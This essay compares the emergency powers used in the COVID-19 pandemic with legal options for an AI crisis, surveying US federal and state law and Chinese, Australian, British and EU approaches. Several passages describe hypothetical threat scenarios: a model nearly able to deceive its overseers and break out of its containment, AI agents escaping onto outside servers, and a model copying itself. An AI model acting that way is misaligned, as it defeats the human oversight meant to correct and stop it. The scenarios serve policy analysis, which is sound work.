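# How an AI crisis differs from a pandemic when governments invoke emergency powers

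## Emergency powers, the COVID-19 precedent and what an AI crisis could be

An emergency power is a legal power that an official may use only after a stated finding or declaration, and that should lapse when the emergency ends. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used such powers on a very large scale to close businesses, tell people to stay at home, waive medical rules and release disaster money. Some people now propose similar powers for a crisis caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI), citing 2020 as the precedent. Others think the precedent is weak. They say that laws for a pandemic already existed, officials could count the deaths, health agencies knew the subject, and no industry had a stake in keeping the virus going. The dispute already has practical consequences. On 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its AI models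 worldwide.

### The four parts of an emergency power

Every emergency power has a trigger, the finding of fact or formal declaration that a law requires before anyone may use the power. The declaration is the official act that states that an emergency exists and so makes the powers available. Legislators have usually written the powers years earlier, and the powers lapse after a date, a vote or a new finding.

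US federal law follows this pattern. Some presidential powers are always available, while others "remain dormant until the President formally declares a national emergency", according to *National Emergency Powers*, a guide from the Congressional Research Service. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, has identified 137 statutory powers that a president's declaration can make available, and 13 more that require a declaration by Congress. These powers exist for crises "moving too fast for Congress to respond", as the Brennan Center puts it. The legislature decides in advance what the executive may do, and the executive decides when to do it. Leaving the timing to the executive is dangerous because the powers include taking over domestic communications and seizing bank accounts.

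Ordinary regulation applies without anyone first finding that there is an emergency. Hospitals, for example, must normally protect patients' records, but an official may suspend that duty in an emergency, as happened in 2020. A law requiring developers to test every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) before release would be ordinary regulation, while a power to stop one release for thirty days after an official had found a grave danger would be an emergency power. The boundary is slightly blurred because governments also hold standing powers that resemble emergency ones. US health officials, for instance, may act to stop a disease from crossing a border or a state line without a presidential declaration.

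It is also not always clear what counts as an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs presidential declarations, does not define the term. The Congressional Research Service (2019) used dictionaries to suggest a definition, "a sudden unforeseen set of circumstances" so dangerous that it calls for prompt action, but added that a court might not find it easy to apply. An AI crisis that researchers have predicted for years does not fit "unforeseen" well, but experts had also predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years, and no COVID-19 declaration failed for that reason.

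### How the declarations of 2020 worked

The World Health Organization (WHO) made the earliest declaration, on 30 January 2020. A week before, its emergency committee had split over the new coronavirus and advised against declaring an emergency. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020) records that when the committee met again, China reported 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and 18 other countries had a total of 83 cases and no deaths. The committee now agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and the Director-General declared a "public health emergency of international concern". The declaration forced governments to do little. WHO issued recommendations, reminded governments of their duty to share information, and asked any country that seriously restricted international traffic to send its reasons within 48 hours. The committee also wanted WHO to explore an intermediate level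 of alert, because the rules only allowed it to declare an emergency or not.

The next day Alex Azar, the US secretary of health and human services, determined that a public health emergency existed nationwide and had existed since 27 January. In the one-sentence text published by his department, HHS (2020), Azar gave only one ground, confirmed cases of the virus. He did not claim that there was already widespread suffering among Americans, and he said that day that the risk to them "remains low", according to ContagionLive's *HHS Declares Public Health Emergency in Response to Novel Coronavirus* (2020). The law required his judgement but set no number of cases, so he could make the finding early.

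Azar needed a further finding before laboratories could use tests that had not gone through normal approval. HHS's *Determination of Public Health Emergency* (2020) based that finding on the outbreak's "significant potential" to affect national security or the health of US citizens abroad, and on 4 February Azar declared that the circumstances justified emergency use of diagnostic tests. Because the finding was about what might happen, it shows that the use of emergency powers does not always depend on a count of deaths.

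State declarations came next. Ballotpedia (2020) lists Washington's governor, Jay Inslee, as the first to declare, on 29 February, with California following on 4 March. By 13 March, when President Donald Trump wrote to his cabinet in a letter that the White House published, 32 states had done so. All 55 governors of states and territories eventually issued a declaration of some kind, the first time that had happened for a single incident, according to Davis, Dedon and colleagues in *Emergency powers and the pandemic* (2023).

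Trump made two declarations on 13 March, under different laws. In Proclamation 9994, printed in the Federal Register (2020), he cited 1,645 infected people in 47 states and the strain that further spread might put on hospitals, and he proclaimed a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, effective 1 March. This let Azar, the health secretary, waive certain requirements of the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid and of the federal medical privacy rule, but only while his own public health emergency declaration was also in force. Trump's letter of the same day was an emergency determination under the Stafford Act, the federal disaster relief law, and it allowed the Federal Emergency Management Agency to provide aid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19*, no president had previously made such a determination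 for the whole country on his own initiative. The Stafford Act has a dedicated relief fund, while the National Emergencies Act provides no money.

None of these federal declarations required anyone to stay at home. Those orders came from governors. In *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders*, Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues (2020) found that 42 states and territories made staying at home compulsory between March and May 2020, beginning with Puerto Rico on 15 March and California on 19 March. The orders covered 73 per cent of US counties, and location data from phones and other devices showed that people moved about less in nearly all of those counties once the orders took effect. Moreland and colleagues are cautious about attributing this drop to the orders, because schools were closing and the news was frightening people in the same weeks.

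Apart from travel bans and quarantines, which Trump had imposed before he declared a national emergency, the federal government mostly used its COVID-19 declarations to loosen rules and send help. Governors issued most of the orders that people and businesses had to obey. A power to shut down an AI model would compel a handful of companies, so the governors' orders are a closer precedent for it than Trump's emergency declaration, Proclamation 9994.

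The measures ended as unevenly as they had begun. Alaska was the first state to end its stay-at-home order, on 24 April 2020. By the end of May, 22 jurisdictions had made their orders advisory, 11 had dropped theirs or let them expire, and a state supreme court had ruled another invalid. The wider emergency declarations continued for three years. Azar's determination would have lapsed without renewal, and HHS (2020) first renewed it in April. Most states had written their emergency laws for short disasters. Davis and colleagues counted more than 750 state bills to limit the powers of governors and health officials in the 2020 and 2021 sessions, of which at least 70 passed.

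President Joe Biden extended the US national emergency in February 2023, but stated in the *Continuation of the National Emergency Concerning the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID–19) Pandemic* (2023) that his administration was planning for its end. Congress then passed a joint resolution, *Public Law 118-3* (2023), to end it sooner. Biden had opposed the resolution but signed it on 10 April, ending the national emergency about a month earlier than planned, according to the AAMC, the association of US medical colleges. The separate public health emergency ran until 11 May, after 90 days' notice to governors, according to HHS's *COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*.

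WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 met for the last time on 4 May 2023. Deaths and hospital admissions were falling and most people had some immunity, but the virus was still circulating and evolving. According to WHO (2023), the members judged that COVID-19 was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event". The Director-General then ended the international emergency, since health services could now manage the disease as part of their ordinary work.

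### What an AI crisis could be

People use the phrase "AI crisis" for events with quite different causes. One is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to break into networks or design a weapon, for example. Another is loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct or stop it. A third is failure that spreads through connected systems, in which many banks, power companies or clinics use the same faulty model and its mistakes spread from one to the next, even though nobody intends harm and the model remains under human control.

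Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined three scenarios from the US government's point of view. In the first, a powerful AI system escapes human control. In the second, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. In the third, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. None of the scenarios is devoted to spreading failures, though they warn that risks from AI could cascade across the usual boundaries between government departments.

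In their account of loss of control, much of what goes wrong happens before anyone is hurt. A company builds a model that speeds up its AI research roughly tenfold. Its staff run capability evaluations to test whether the model could cause serious harm. The results suggest that it is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably and that it can find holes in the software that contains it. In daily work it behaves like a helpful assistant, but the evaluators don't believe they could tell if it were lying. The company uses the model internally anyway, because it fears that a less careful competitor will get there first, and loses control of the process.

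Wasil and colleagues present this scenario as plausible rather than certain, and they concede that some of the threats become much less likely if their assumptions about AI progress all prove false. The scenario is hypothetical and gives no evidence of how often such events would happen. It does show that a government that wanted to act in time would have to act at the evaluation, before it could point to any victims. They recommend that the government write down in advance the "triggers" that would activate its response plans.

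Three hypothetical cases help test the comparison with COVID-19. In one, AI-run cyberattacks have shut hospitals. Patients are already in obvious danger, but officials may not know which model the attackers used or whether switching it off would stop them.

In the escaped-agents case, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) run on outside servers, where the company that built them cannot direct or stop them. They have done no damage yet. The company might ask for help or play down the problem.

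In the test-result case, an evaluation of an unreleased model shows a dangerous ability, but no incident has occurred. An official has only a document to act on, and the developer may dispute what it means.

The hospital case is closest to mid-March 2020, when Trump could cite infections in almost every state. The escaped agents look more like late January, when there were few known cases outside China, none of them fatal, and nobody was certain how far the virus had spread. Nothing in the COVID-19 timeline matches the test result. The equivalent would be a laboratory finding the virus in a freezer, studying it, and warning the health secretary before anyone fell ill.

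### Where the comparison came from

The comparison entered the debate about AI early in the pandemic, though not as an argument for emergency powers. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, published *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) during the first wave. "Slow takeoff" is the hypothesis that advanced AI will transform the world over years rather than overnight. In the version she used, the world's economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Many people in the field found slow takeoff reassuring because it would give institutions time to respond. Krakovna asked how well institutions had used the time they had to respond to the virus.

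Krakovna looked at three advantages that a slow crisis should offer. The first was learning from experience. Governments had met earlier epidemics such as SARS, but those lessons carried over poorly to a virus that people could spread without symptoms, and lessons from today's AI might carry over just as poorly to more general AI. The second was warning signs. Western countries had at least a month's notice from China in which to buy protective equipment and build up testing, but most did not use it. The third was consensus on the problem. People were still calling the virus "overblown" in March 2020, so a government that wanted to act in time had to act before there was agreement and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, and concluded that slow takeoff might not be much safer than fast takeoff unless institutions improved.

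Rohin Shah, who then edited the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, replied that the two cases differed in important ways. He first argued that the pandemic had created problems nobody had recent experience of, such as those in supply chains, whereas he expected the underlying causes of misbehaviour in AI systems to stay much the same as the systems grew stronger. This was his weakest point. Another reader objected that governments had also failed at problems they understood well, and Shah accepted that novelty did not explain away the failure.

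Shah's point about timing has held up better. He said most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. The formal steps took less time, with 42 days between Azar's determination and Trump's proclamation. Two months was too slow for a virus, but it might be ample for AI if the relevant decisions stretched over several years. However, he thought AI would probably bring no "specific crisis mode" to speed up decisions, and warning signs might appear without leading to action on the most serious risk. In 2020, a series of official acts made it clear to everybody that normal procedure was over, and he doubted that anything would do the same for AI.

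Shah also argued that people can prevent harm from AI at its source, because somebody has to choose to build and deploy a dangerous system, whereas a new virus arises whether or not anyone wants it and governments can only limit the damage. Krakovna answered that pandemics have sources too, and that governments could reduce contact with the wild animals that carry viruses and tighten laboratory safety. She also disputed the supply-chain example, saying that anyone who expected a global respiratory pandemic could have foreseen a shortage of masks. Shah granted that prevention could make pandemics rarer but doubted that it could eliminate them with current technology.

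Shah seems to have the better argument in this last exchange, but its implications for emergency powers depend on the case. If the harm has an identifiable maker, a government can write standing rules for the maker and may have less need of emergency powers. That works in the test-result case if the rules exist and cover the ability the test revealed. It helps much less in the hospital case, where the attackers already have the model. If the rules do not exist, emergency powers become more useful, because an official could give the maker an order, which was never possible with a virus.

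Krakovna revisited her post after the Omicron variant had spread, and still endorsed the analogy. She added new examples of failure: the British government had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, and several countries had banned travel to keep Omicron out when it was already spreading inside their borders. But she thought governments had generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus, which gave her some hope. Institutions may get better at reading warnings of a kind they have seen before. She guessed that smaller AI accidents might also prepare them for a large one.

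### The claimed differences

Krakovna was asking whether institutions would use the time they had. People who now cite the pandemic as a precedent for emergency powers ask something narrower, namely whether a legal tool that worked in one kind of crisis, or at least existed there, would suit another. Their critics point to disanalogies, differences between two cases that weaken an inference from one to the other. Six of them deserve a test:

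1. Legislators had written a trigger for health emergencies before 2020, and they have written none that fits AI.
2. Officials could count infections and deaths, while harm from AI may leave nothing to count until it is too late.
3. Governments employed their own experts on disease, but most experts on frontier models work for the companies that build them.
4. The public broadly agreed that there was an emergency, and would not agree about AI.
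5. No industry made the virus or profited from its spread. A few rich and influential companies make frontier models and could resist.
6. Infections eventually fell and the declarations ended, whereas nobody can say what the end of an AI emergency would look like.

An early, blunt version of the last of these appears in *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post from later in the pandemic. The post predicted that general AI, once built, "will not go away even after millions are dead". It based this prediction on COVID-19, which did not go away either, so the prediction is less of a contrast with the pandemic than it sounds.

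So it makes sense to ask first, for each difference, whether the pandemic really had the feature that AI is supposed to lack. It may not have had public agreement, for example, since many people were comparing the virus to flu in March 2020. If the pandemic did have the feature, the next question is whether AI lacks it in all three of the invented cases, only some, or none. If AI does lack it, the last question is whether that weakens the case for emergency powers, strengthens it, or changes which powers are needed.

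Critics often skip the question of which emergency powers officials should have if they cannot count the harm from an AI system. A sceptic will conclude that officials should have no power to shut anything down, because they could never show that they were right to use it. Someone more worried will conclude that officials need that power sooner, because they will have no rising curve of harm as a warning. It would also be reasonable to conclude that officials most need the power to go on site and run the tests themselves.

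## Which laws allow a declaration, and on what finding

Before 2020, Congress had already passed a law allowing the government to declare a health emergency. It has passed no equivalent for AI, but a US president could probably declare an AI emergency now under a statute that leaves the word "emergency" undefined. It is less clear what officials could do next, because Congress wrote the powers that follow a declaration for diseases, disasters, foreign threats and radio stations. Several of the available laws provide either a way to declare an emergency or a useful power, but not both.

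### Section 319 and the health secretary

Alex Azar, the secretary of health and human services, declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020 under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. The section leaves the decision to the secretary, after any necessary consultation with public health officials. The secretary must determine that a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency, or that such an emergency "otherwise exists", for example because of a significant outbreak or a bioterrorist attack. The determination lasts for 90 days unless the secretary ends it sooner, and can be renewed on the same facts. The secretary must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of each determination or renewal, but does not need its approval.

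The section then lets the secretary take "such action as may be appropriate", a broad phrase that officials read more narrowly. According to ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*, a guide from the health department's preparedness office, the action must be consistent with the secretary's other legal authorities. The secretary can make grants, sign contracts, pay for research, spend from an emergency fund, hire temporary staff without the usual competition and loosen the rules on prescribing controlled drugs by telemedicine. If the president has also declared an emergency or disaster, the secretary can waive certain Medicare and Medicaid rules. Almost every item on the list provides money, staff or relief from a rule, and none lets the secretary close a business.

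These powers suit an epidemic because much of the work is treating more patients than usual, and the health department already pays for treatment and sets many of the rules. In an AI crisis, somebody might have to find copies of a model, cut off access to it or switch it off, and Section 319 does not help with any of those tasks.

Health law also provides for several kinds of declaration, each for a particular purpose. Azar made a separate one for diagnostic tests in February 2020. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As* describes another, which protects the makers of vaccines and other countermeasures from lawsuits and which the secretary can issue before any emergency begins. Officials can release supplies from the national stockpile without a declaration. In 2020 they could choose among several findings, including some about what might happen, and each allowed a specific action.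 AI law does not match findings to actions in this way, and that is a bigger gap than the lack of permission to declare an emergency.

Section 319 covers more than infections. The department has declared public health emergencies after hurricanes and, in 2017, over opioid addiction. If AI-run attacks had shut hospitals, the secretary could reasonably find that a public health emergency existed. The waivers would help other hospitals take the patients, but they would not take the model away from the attackers. In the escaped-agents case nobody is ill, so the finding would be very hard to make. In the test-result case, if the model could help someone make a pathogen, the secretary might be able to spend from the emergency fund, which is available when there is significant potential for a public health emergency. The money could pay for laboratories and vaccine research, but spending it would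 not stop the developer from releasing the model.

### The National Emergencies Act and the argument of 2023

A president who wanted to declare an AI emergency would most likely use the National Emergencies Act. Its central provision lets the president declare a national emergency if an act of Congress grants a special power for use during one. The president must immediately send the proclamation to Congress and publish it, but the provision sets no factual test for declaring an emergency.

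The House version of the National Emergencies Act would have required the president to find that a proclamation was essential to defend the Constitution and to protect the country's safety or well-being, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* (2019). A Senate committee removed this requirement because it considered the wording too broad and unclear, and worried that presidents might treat it as a new grant of authority to declare emergencies. Without it, any limit has to come from the other statute the president invokes. The Congressional Research Service thought a court might decline to rule on a declaration at all, because the Act gives judges no standard to apply.

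Presidents have declared national emergencies over very different things. Before the National Emergencies Act, these included a banking crisis in 1933 and a postal strike in 1970. Trump declared one at the southern border in February 2019. Opponents argued in court that no emergency existed, but it remained in force until Biden ended it in January 2021, calling it "unwarranted". A declaration over AI would not be unusual by comparison, even in the test-result case, where the only evidence is a document. Congress could vote to end the emergency under the fast-track procedures described in the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), which let a simple majority in each chamber bring the matter to a final vote, but the president could veto the result.

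The declaration does little, however, until the president specifies which statutes he will use. After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush listed provisions of military and coast guard law. Trump's proclamation of March 2020 relied on a single power to waive health programme rules. A president declaring an AI emergency might have few statutes to list.

In 2023 The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argued that the president should declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act "or otherwise", if only to work out when a pause in AI development was necessary. An open letter had recently asked AI companies to pause, but the article considered this naive because the profit motive would stop them. It cited a 5 per cent estimate of the chance that AI would exterminate humanity and pointed out that many people would not cross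 a road at those odds. After declaring the emergency, the president would issue an executive order putting non-voting directors, paid by the government, on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. These directors could read any internal document about AI development and would report to the president and Congress. The order would expire after a year unless the government renewed it.

The plan has some merit as a way to find out what the companies are doing, and it would help most in the test-result case. The legal argument is much weaker. The Act activates powers that other statutes contain, and the article names no emergency statute that would let a president appoint company directors. It relies mainly on an inherent presidential power, which a declaration under the Act would neither create nor enlarge. The obvious obstacle is the Supreme Court's decision against President Harry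 Truman, who had seized the steel industry during the Korean War without approval from Congress. The New Republic answered that steel was no threat to the state's existence and that the directors it proposed would only collect intelligence. It added that in a true emergency the president could ignore the Court, as Abraham Lincoln had ignored a chief justice in 1861.

### Foreign threats and IEEPA

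The most promising statute for the president's list is IEEPA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed the laws that the US government might apply to AI without new legislation in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. IEEPA was the sole or main statute in 65 of the 71 national emergencies that they counted.

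To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The hospital case fits if the attackers are abroad. The president might not need a new declaration, because President Barack Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad in April 2015. President Joe Biden relied on that declaration in his AI executive order of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers.

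The requirement of a foreign source is harder to meet when the danger begins inside an American company. Suppose a California developer's agents escape, or its unreleased model does alarmingly well on a test of hacking ability. Government lawyers could argue that the real threat is a foreign state stealing or misusing the technology. This argument is plausible for a model that is dangerously good at hacking, but rather strained for agents that nobody is directing.

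If the president gets past this point, his powers are broad. The U.S. Code allows him to investigate, block, regulate or prohibit the use, transfer or export of property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". He can also demand records and sworn reports, which would help officials who do not know what a model can do. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could make American companies pass safety evaluations before they sell AI subscriptions abroad. Such a restriction would immediately affect a company with customers around the world, but the company could still sell at home and use the model internally.

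IEEPA also bars the president from regulating the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, and the statutory examples include films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds. Model weights might qualify because they are a file that people can copy and send, but nobody reads them for their content, and they are useful mainly because a computer can run them. The Institute for Law & AI regards the question as unsettled. Congress excluded certain controlled exports from the exemption, but it defined them by reference to two sections that it repealed in 2018, so the exclusion does not settle the question.

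### Disaster aid and production orders

The Stafford Act is much easier to invoke. Under the U.S. Code, an emergency is any occasion when the president determines that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". The cause does not matter. The president can act before anything has happened, as when a hurricane is approaching, according to the Congressional Research Service. So he could at least argue that the definition covers the escaped agents, and perhaps the test result.

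A "major disaster" declaration makes more aid available than an emergency declaration, but its requirements are harder to meet. FEMA's *Stafford Act* states that the president can declare a major disaster only when a governor or tribal leader asks for it, though he can sometimes declare an emergency without a request. The event must also be a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* considers whether attacks that involve neither fire nor explosion, such as mass shootings and chemical gas attacks, qualify. A cyberattack that shut hospitals by locking their computers would raise the same question.

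In either case, the Act provides supplemental resources, which states must almost always request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023). The hospitals would welcome these resources, but the Act gives officials no obvious way to order an AI company to do anything.

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, allows the president to give companies orders. It mostly requires no declaration of emergency, so it is not strictly an emergency power. The president must be acting for the "national defense", and Bullock and colleagues show that Congress has widened that term to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The disaster law's emergency preparedness provisions in turn cover any "accidental or man-caused event" (*42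 USC 5195a*). An AI incident could fit this wording fairly comfortably. In 2018 Congress renewed the Act until September 2025, so most of its powers depend on a further extension after that date.

During the pandemic, officials used the Act to require companies to put government orders for masks and ventilators ahead of other work. The Defense Department also spent $133 million on mask production and $138 million on vaccine supply chains in the spring of 2020. An equivalent in an AI crisis would be to give the people hunting the escaped agents priority access to cloud computing, or to give the hospitals priority access to replacement equipment.

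In the pandemic, officials used priority orders under the Act to make companies produce more. Using the Act to stop an AI company would be very different, and officials would be asking a court to accept that the same wording allows it. The Institute for Law & AI describes two possible methods. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety requirements, or it could order a developer to prioritize work other than a dangerous model. In its memo, the institute calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the Act and considers it unlikely, given how cautious recent administrations have been.

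The Act's power to collect information looks more useful. Biden used it in the same October 2023 order to make developers of powerful models report on their training, security and safety test results. The Commerce Department said companies had begun to report by the end of January 2024. Critics objected that the Act concerned production and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found those objections legally dubious, but acknowledged that continuous reporting was unusual because earlier surveys had been one-off studies of an industry. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a later president could try the same approach if the power is in force.

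For the test-result case, this is probably the best that existing federal law offers short of an order to stop. Officials could obtain the evaluation and the data behind it. The Act also lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust lawsuits, so several developers could agree to delay similar models if all of them were willing.

### Radio stations and the powers of governors

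Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) looks most like a shutdown power. Under subsection (c), once the president proclaims that there is a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency, he may close or take over radio stations if he considers it necessary for national security or defence. He may do the same with certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles.

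Congress had in mind radio transmitters that might guide enemy aircraft, but the Institute for Law & AI says the wording could arguably cover most of the computers and data centres that companies use for AI. Under that reading, a president could order a data centre to close. Servers are hard to classify as navigational aids, however, and the Institute considers such a use unlikely and "completely unprecedented". The subsection on wire communications would be less useful, because it requires a state or threat of war. Even if a court accepted the argument, the president would have to close a whole data centre, including any systems that hospitals and banks run there, to stop one program.

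Governors may be better placed to declare an emergency over AI. The Texas disaster law covers the occurrence or imminent threat of severe damage from "any natural or man-made cause" and specifically mentions a cybersecurity event. California's Emergency Services Act lists cyberterrorism, alongside fire, flood and epidemic, among the conditions that can justify a state of emergency. California's governor must find disaster or extreme peril on a scale likely to be too much for a single city or county, and can then exercise the state's police power in the affected area and commandeer private property if the state pays for it.

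Governor Gavin Newsom relied on this California law for the stay-at-home order of March 2020. Several of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, so the governor might have broader emergency power over them than any other official. This would match 2020, when most binding orders came from the states. Nobody has used the law against an AI model, and a developer would certainly argue that federal law or the Constitution prevented it. An unfavourable test result would be hard to describe as extreme peril, and a governor's order would not apply to servers in Virginia.

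California and New York have also passed laws on frontier AI, but these require incident reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares them with Chinese policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. The reports could supply the facts for a declaration, but the officials who received them would still need authority under another law to stop a model in an emergency.

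### The three cases under US law

The table applies each law to the three invented cases. It assumes that the Defense Production Act's powers are in force.

| Law and required finding | Hospital case | Escaped-agents case | Test-result case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 319: a public health emergency exists | Probably met. Helps patients and hospitals. | Not met while nobody's health is at risk. | Probably not met. Preparation money possible if the danger is a pathogen. |
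| National Emergencies Act: a national emergency exists, with no definition | Met. Needs another statute to supply a power. | Met if the president says so. Needs another statute. | Met if the president says so. Needs another statute. |
| IEEPA: an extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | Met if the attackers are abroad. Can block their property and transactions. | Doubtful for a US company's agents. Stronger if foreigners run or shelter them. | Arguable if foreign misuse is the danger. Might restrict foreign access. |
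| Stafford Act emergency: federal help needed to save lives or avert a catastrophe | Met. Brings money, staff and equipment. | Arguable. Little to spend the aid on. | Weak. Little to spend the aid on. |
| Defense Production Act: action serves the national defence | Met. Priority orders for equipment. | Probably met. Priority access to computing, and information from the developer. | Probably met. Test data, and a voluntary pause by companies. |
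| Section 706: a proclaimed emergency, and closure necessary for national security | Met. Closing data centres is legally doubtful and could harm hospitals. | Met if proclaimed. Might close some US servers, on a doubtful reading. | Met if proclaimed. Same doubt, and the model may not be running. |
| State disaster laws: disaster or serious peril | Met. Broad orders inside one state. | Arguable where the law covers an imminent threat. | Difficult. No visible peril. |

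The president can find grounds to declare an AI emergency under each of these laws, most easily the National Emergencies Act. He has much more trouble finding a lawful order to stop the model, because the declaration generally brings few suitable powers. IEEPA could still be a strong tool where the foreign connection is real, and a governor might be able to do something that the president cannot. Export control law is another possibility, since the Commerce Department can apply it by letter without a new declaration.

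In a memo, the Institute for Law & AI asked whether existing law could support a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing chips, the building of models and their release, and its short answer was "no". That answer does not settle whether a president could stop one model for a month, which is a much smaller task. A president might manage it with a law that could never support a permanent licensing system, particularly if the company preferred to comply.

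Officials sometimes need to do something other than stop the model. In the hospital case, an order to the developer would not stop attackers who have a copy of the weights. Money, staff and replacement equipment would help, and US law provides these quite well. In the case of the escaped agents, officials need to locate servers, possibly in several countries, and get their owners to disconnect them. The law falls furthest short in the test-result case, where an order to one company would work but no emergency statute clearly authorises it.

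A declaration could also have an effect without any legal power behind it. Shah, the newsletter editor who answered Krakovna in 2020, doubted that people would get any signal that an AI crisis had begun. A presidential proclamation might provide one, even if it cited only a weak statute. Cloud companies might then check their servers voluntarily, and a developer might postpone a release rather than defy the president in public. These possible effects are a reason to declare, but not a very reliable one, because they depend on the cooperation of the company whose judgement is in question.

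### China, Australia, Britain and the European Union

China has put AI into its national emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as an area for monitoring and prevention. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. TC260, a national standards committee, published draft guidelines on emergencies involving generative AI in December 2024 and an updated version in September 2025.

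The guidelines follow the structure of China's Emergency Response Law. AI service providers should move through four stages in order, which are prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues report that the guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering, and that they recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

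The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an article on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's site, calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. That is a fair description of what China has written down, but the plan doesn't define a finding that lets an official stop a model. The entry on a list of hazards is only a prompt for agencies to watch for something, and the guidelines only give companies a procedure. Zhang and colleagues describe emergency preparedness in China as underdeveloped, and observe that current measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

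Chinese officials may need such a finding less. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. This ordinary regulation gives the state a chance to object in the test-result case without declaring an emergency. It would help less with a model that a company used only internally. The assessment also covers topics such as socialist values and discrimination, as well as reliability. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to safeguards at particular capability thresholds.

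Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents within the existing Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, which assigns each type of hazard to particular ministers and agencies. The Strategist argues that AI incidents would be wrongly classed as cyber incidents. A cyber incident affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. If a chatbot coaches someone in making a biological weapon, all the systems are working and nobody has broken into them. If a model evades its operator and copies itself, the harm comes from the model's own behaviour.

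The argument is convincing for the weapons example but less convincing for the others. The hospital case is clearly a cyber incident, since the hospitals' systems are unavailable. The escaped agents might also count if they broke into the outside servers, but not if they used ordinary rented accounts. The test-result case falls outside the definition, so cyber officials would have no basis for acting in the case where early action would do the most good.

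The Strategist also warns that government would call the wrong people, because AI developers, data centre operators and AI safety institutes have few connections with Australia's emergency managers. It recommends that a plan settle in advance who can authorise measures such as restricting access to a model, withdrawing an AI service or isolating the affected systems. But if the minister has no legal power to order a company in San Francisco to take these measures, a plan will not create that power.

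British ministers have a much more general law, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It applies when an event or situation threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as by causing loss of life or disrupting communications or health services. The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur, and ministers must urgently need new rules because existing law is inadequate or too slow. They can then make regulations that prohibit specified activities or requisition property. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of going before Parliament if it has not approved them.

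Part 2 of the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has both a trigger that an AI crisis could meet and powers that ministers could use in response. Ministers could use it in the hospital case and could reasonably argue for using it in the escaped-agents case. The test result is harder, because someone would have to show that serious damage was about to occur. The pandemic gives a reason not to rely on this law, since ministers may not choose a general emergency law even when one is available. The British government never used Part 2 for COVID-19. It imposed the lockdown in England under public health legislation from 1984 and asked Parliament for a new Coronavirus Act. Part 2 would also bind only people in the United Kingdom, and few of the companies that build frontier models keep the models there.

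Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model for systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, without declaring an emergency. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market, or have it withdrawn or recalled, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The Act set August 2026 as the date the Commission could begin enforcing these rules.

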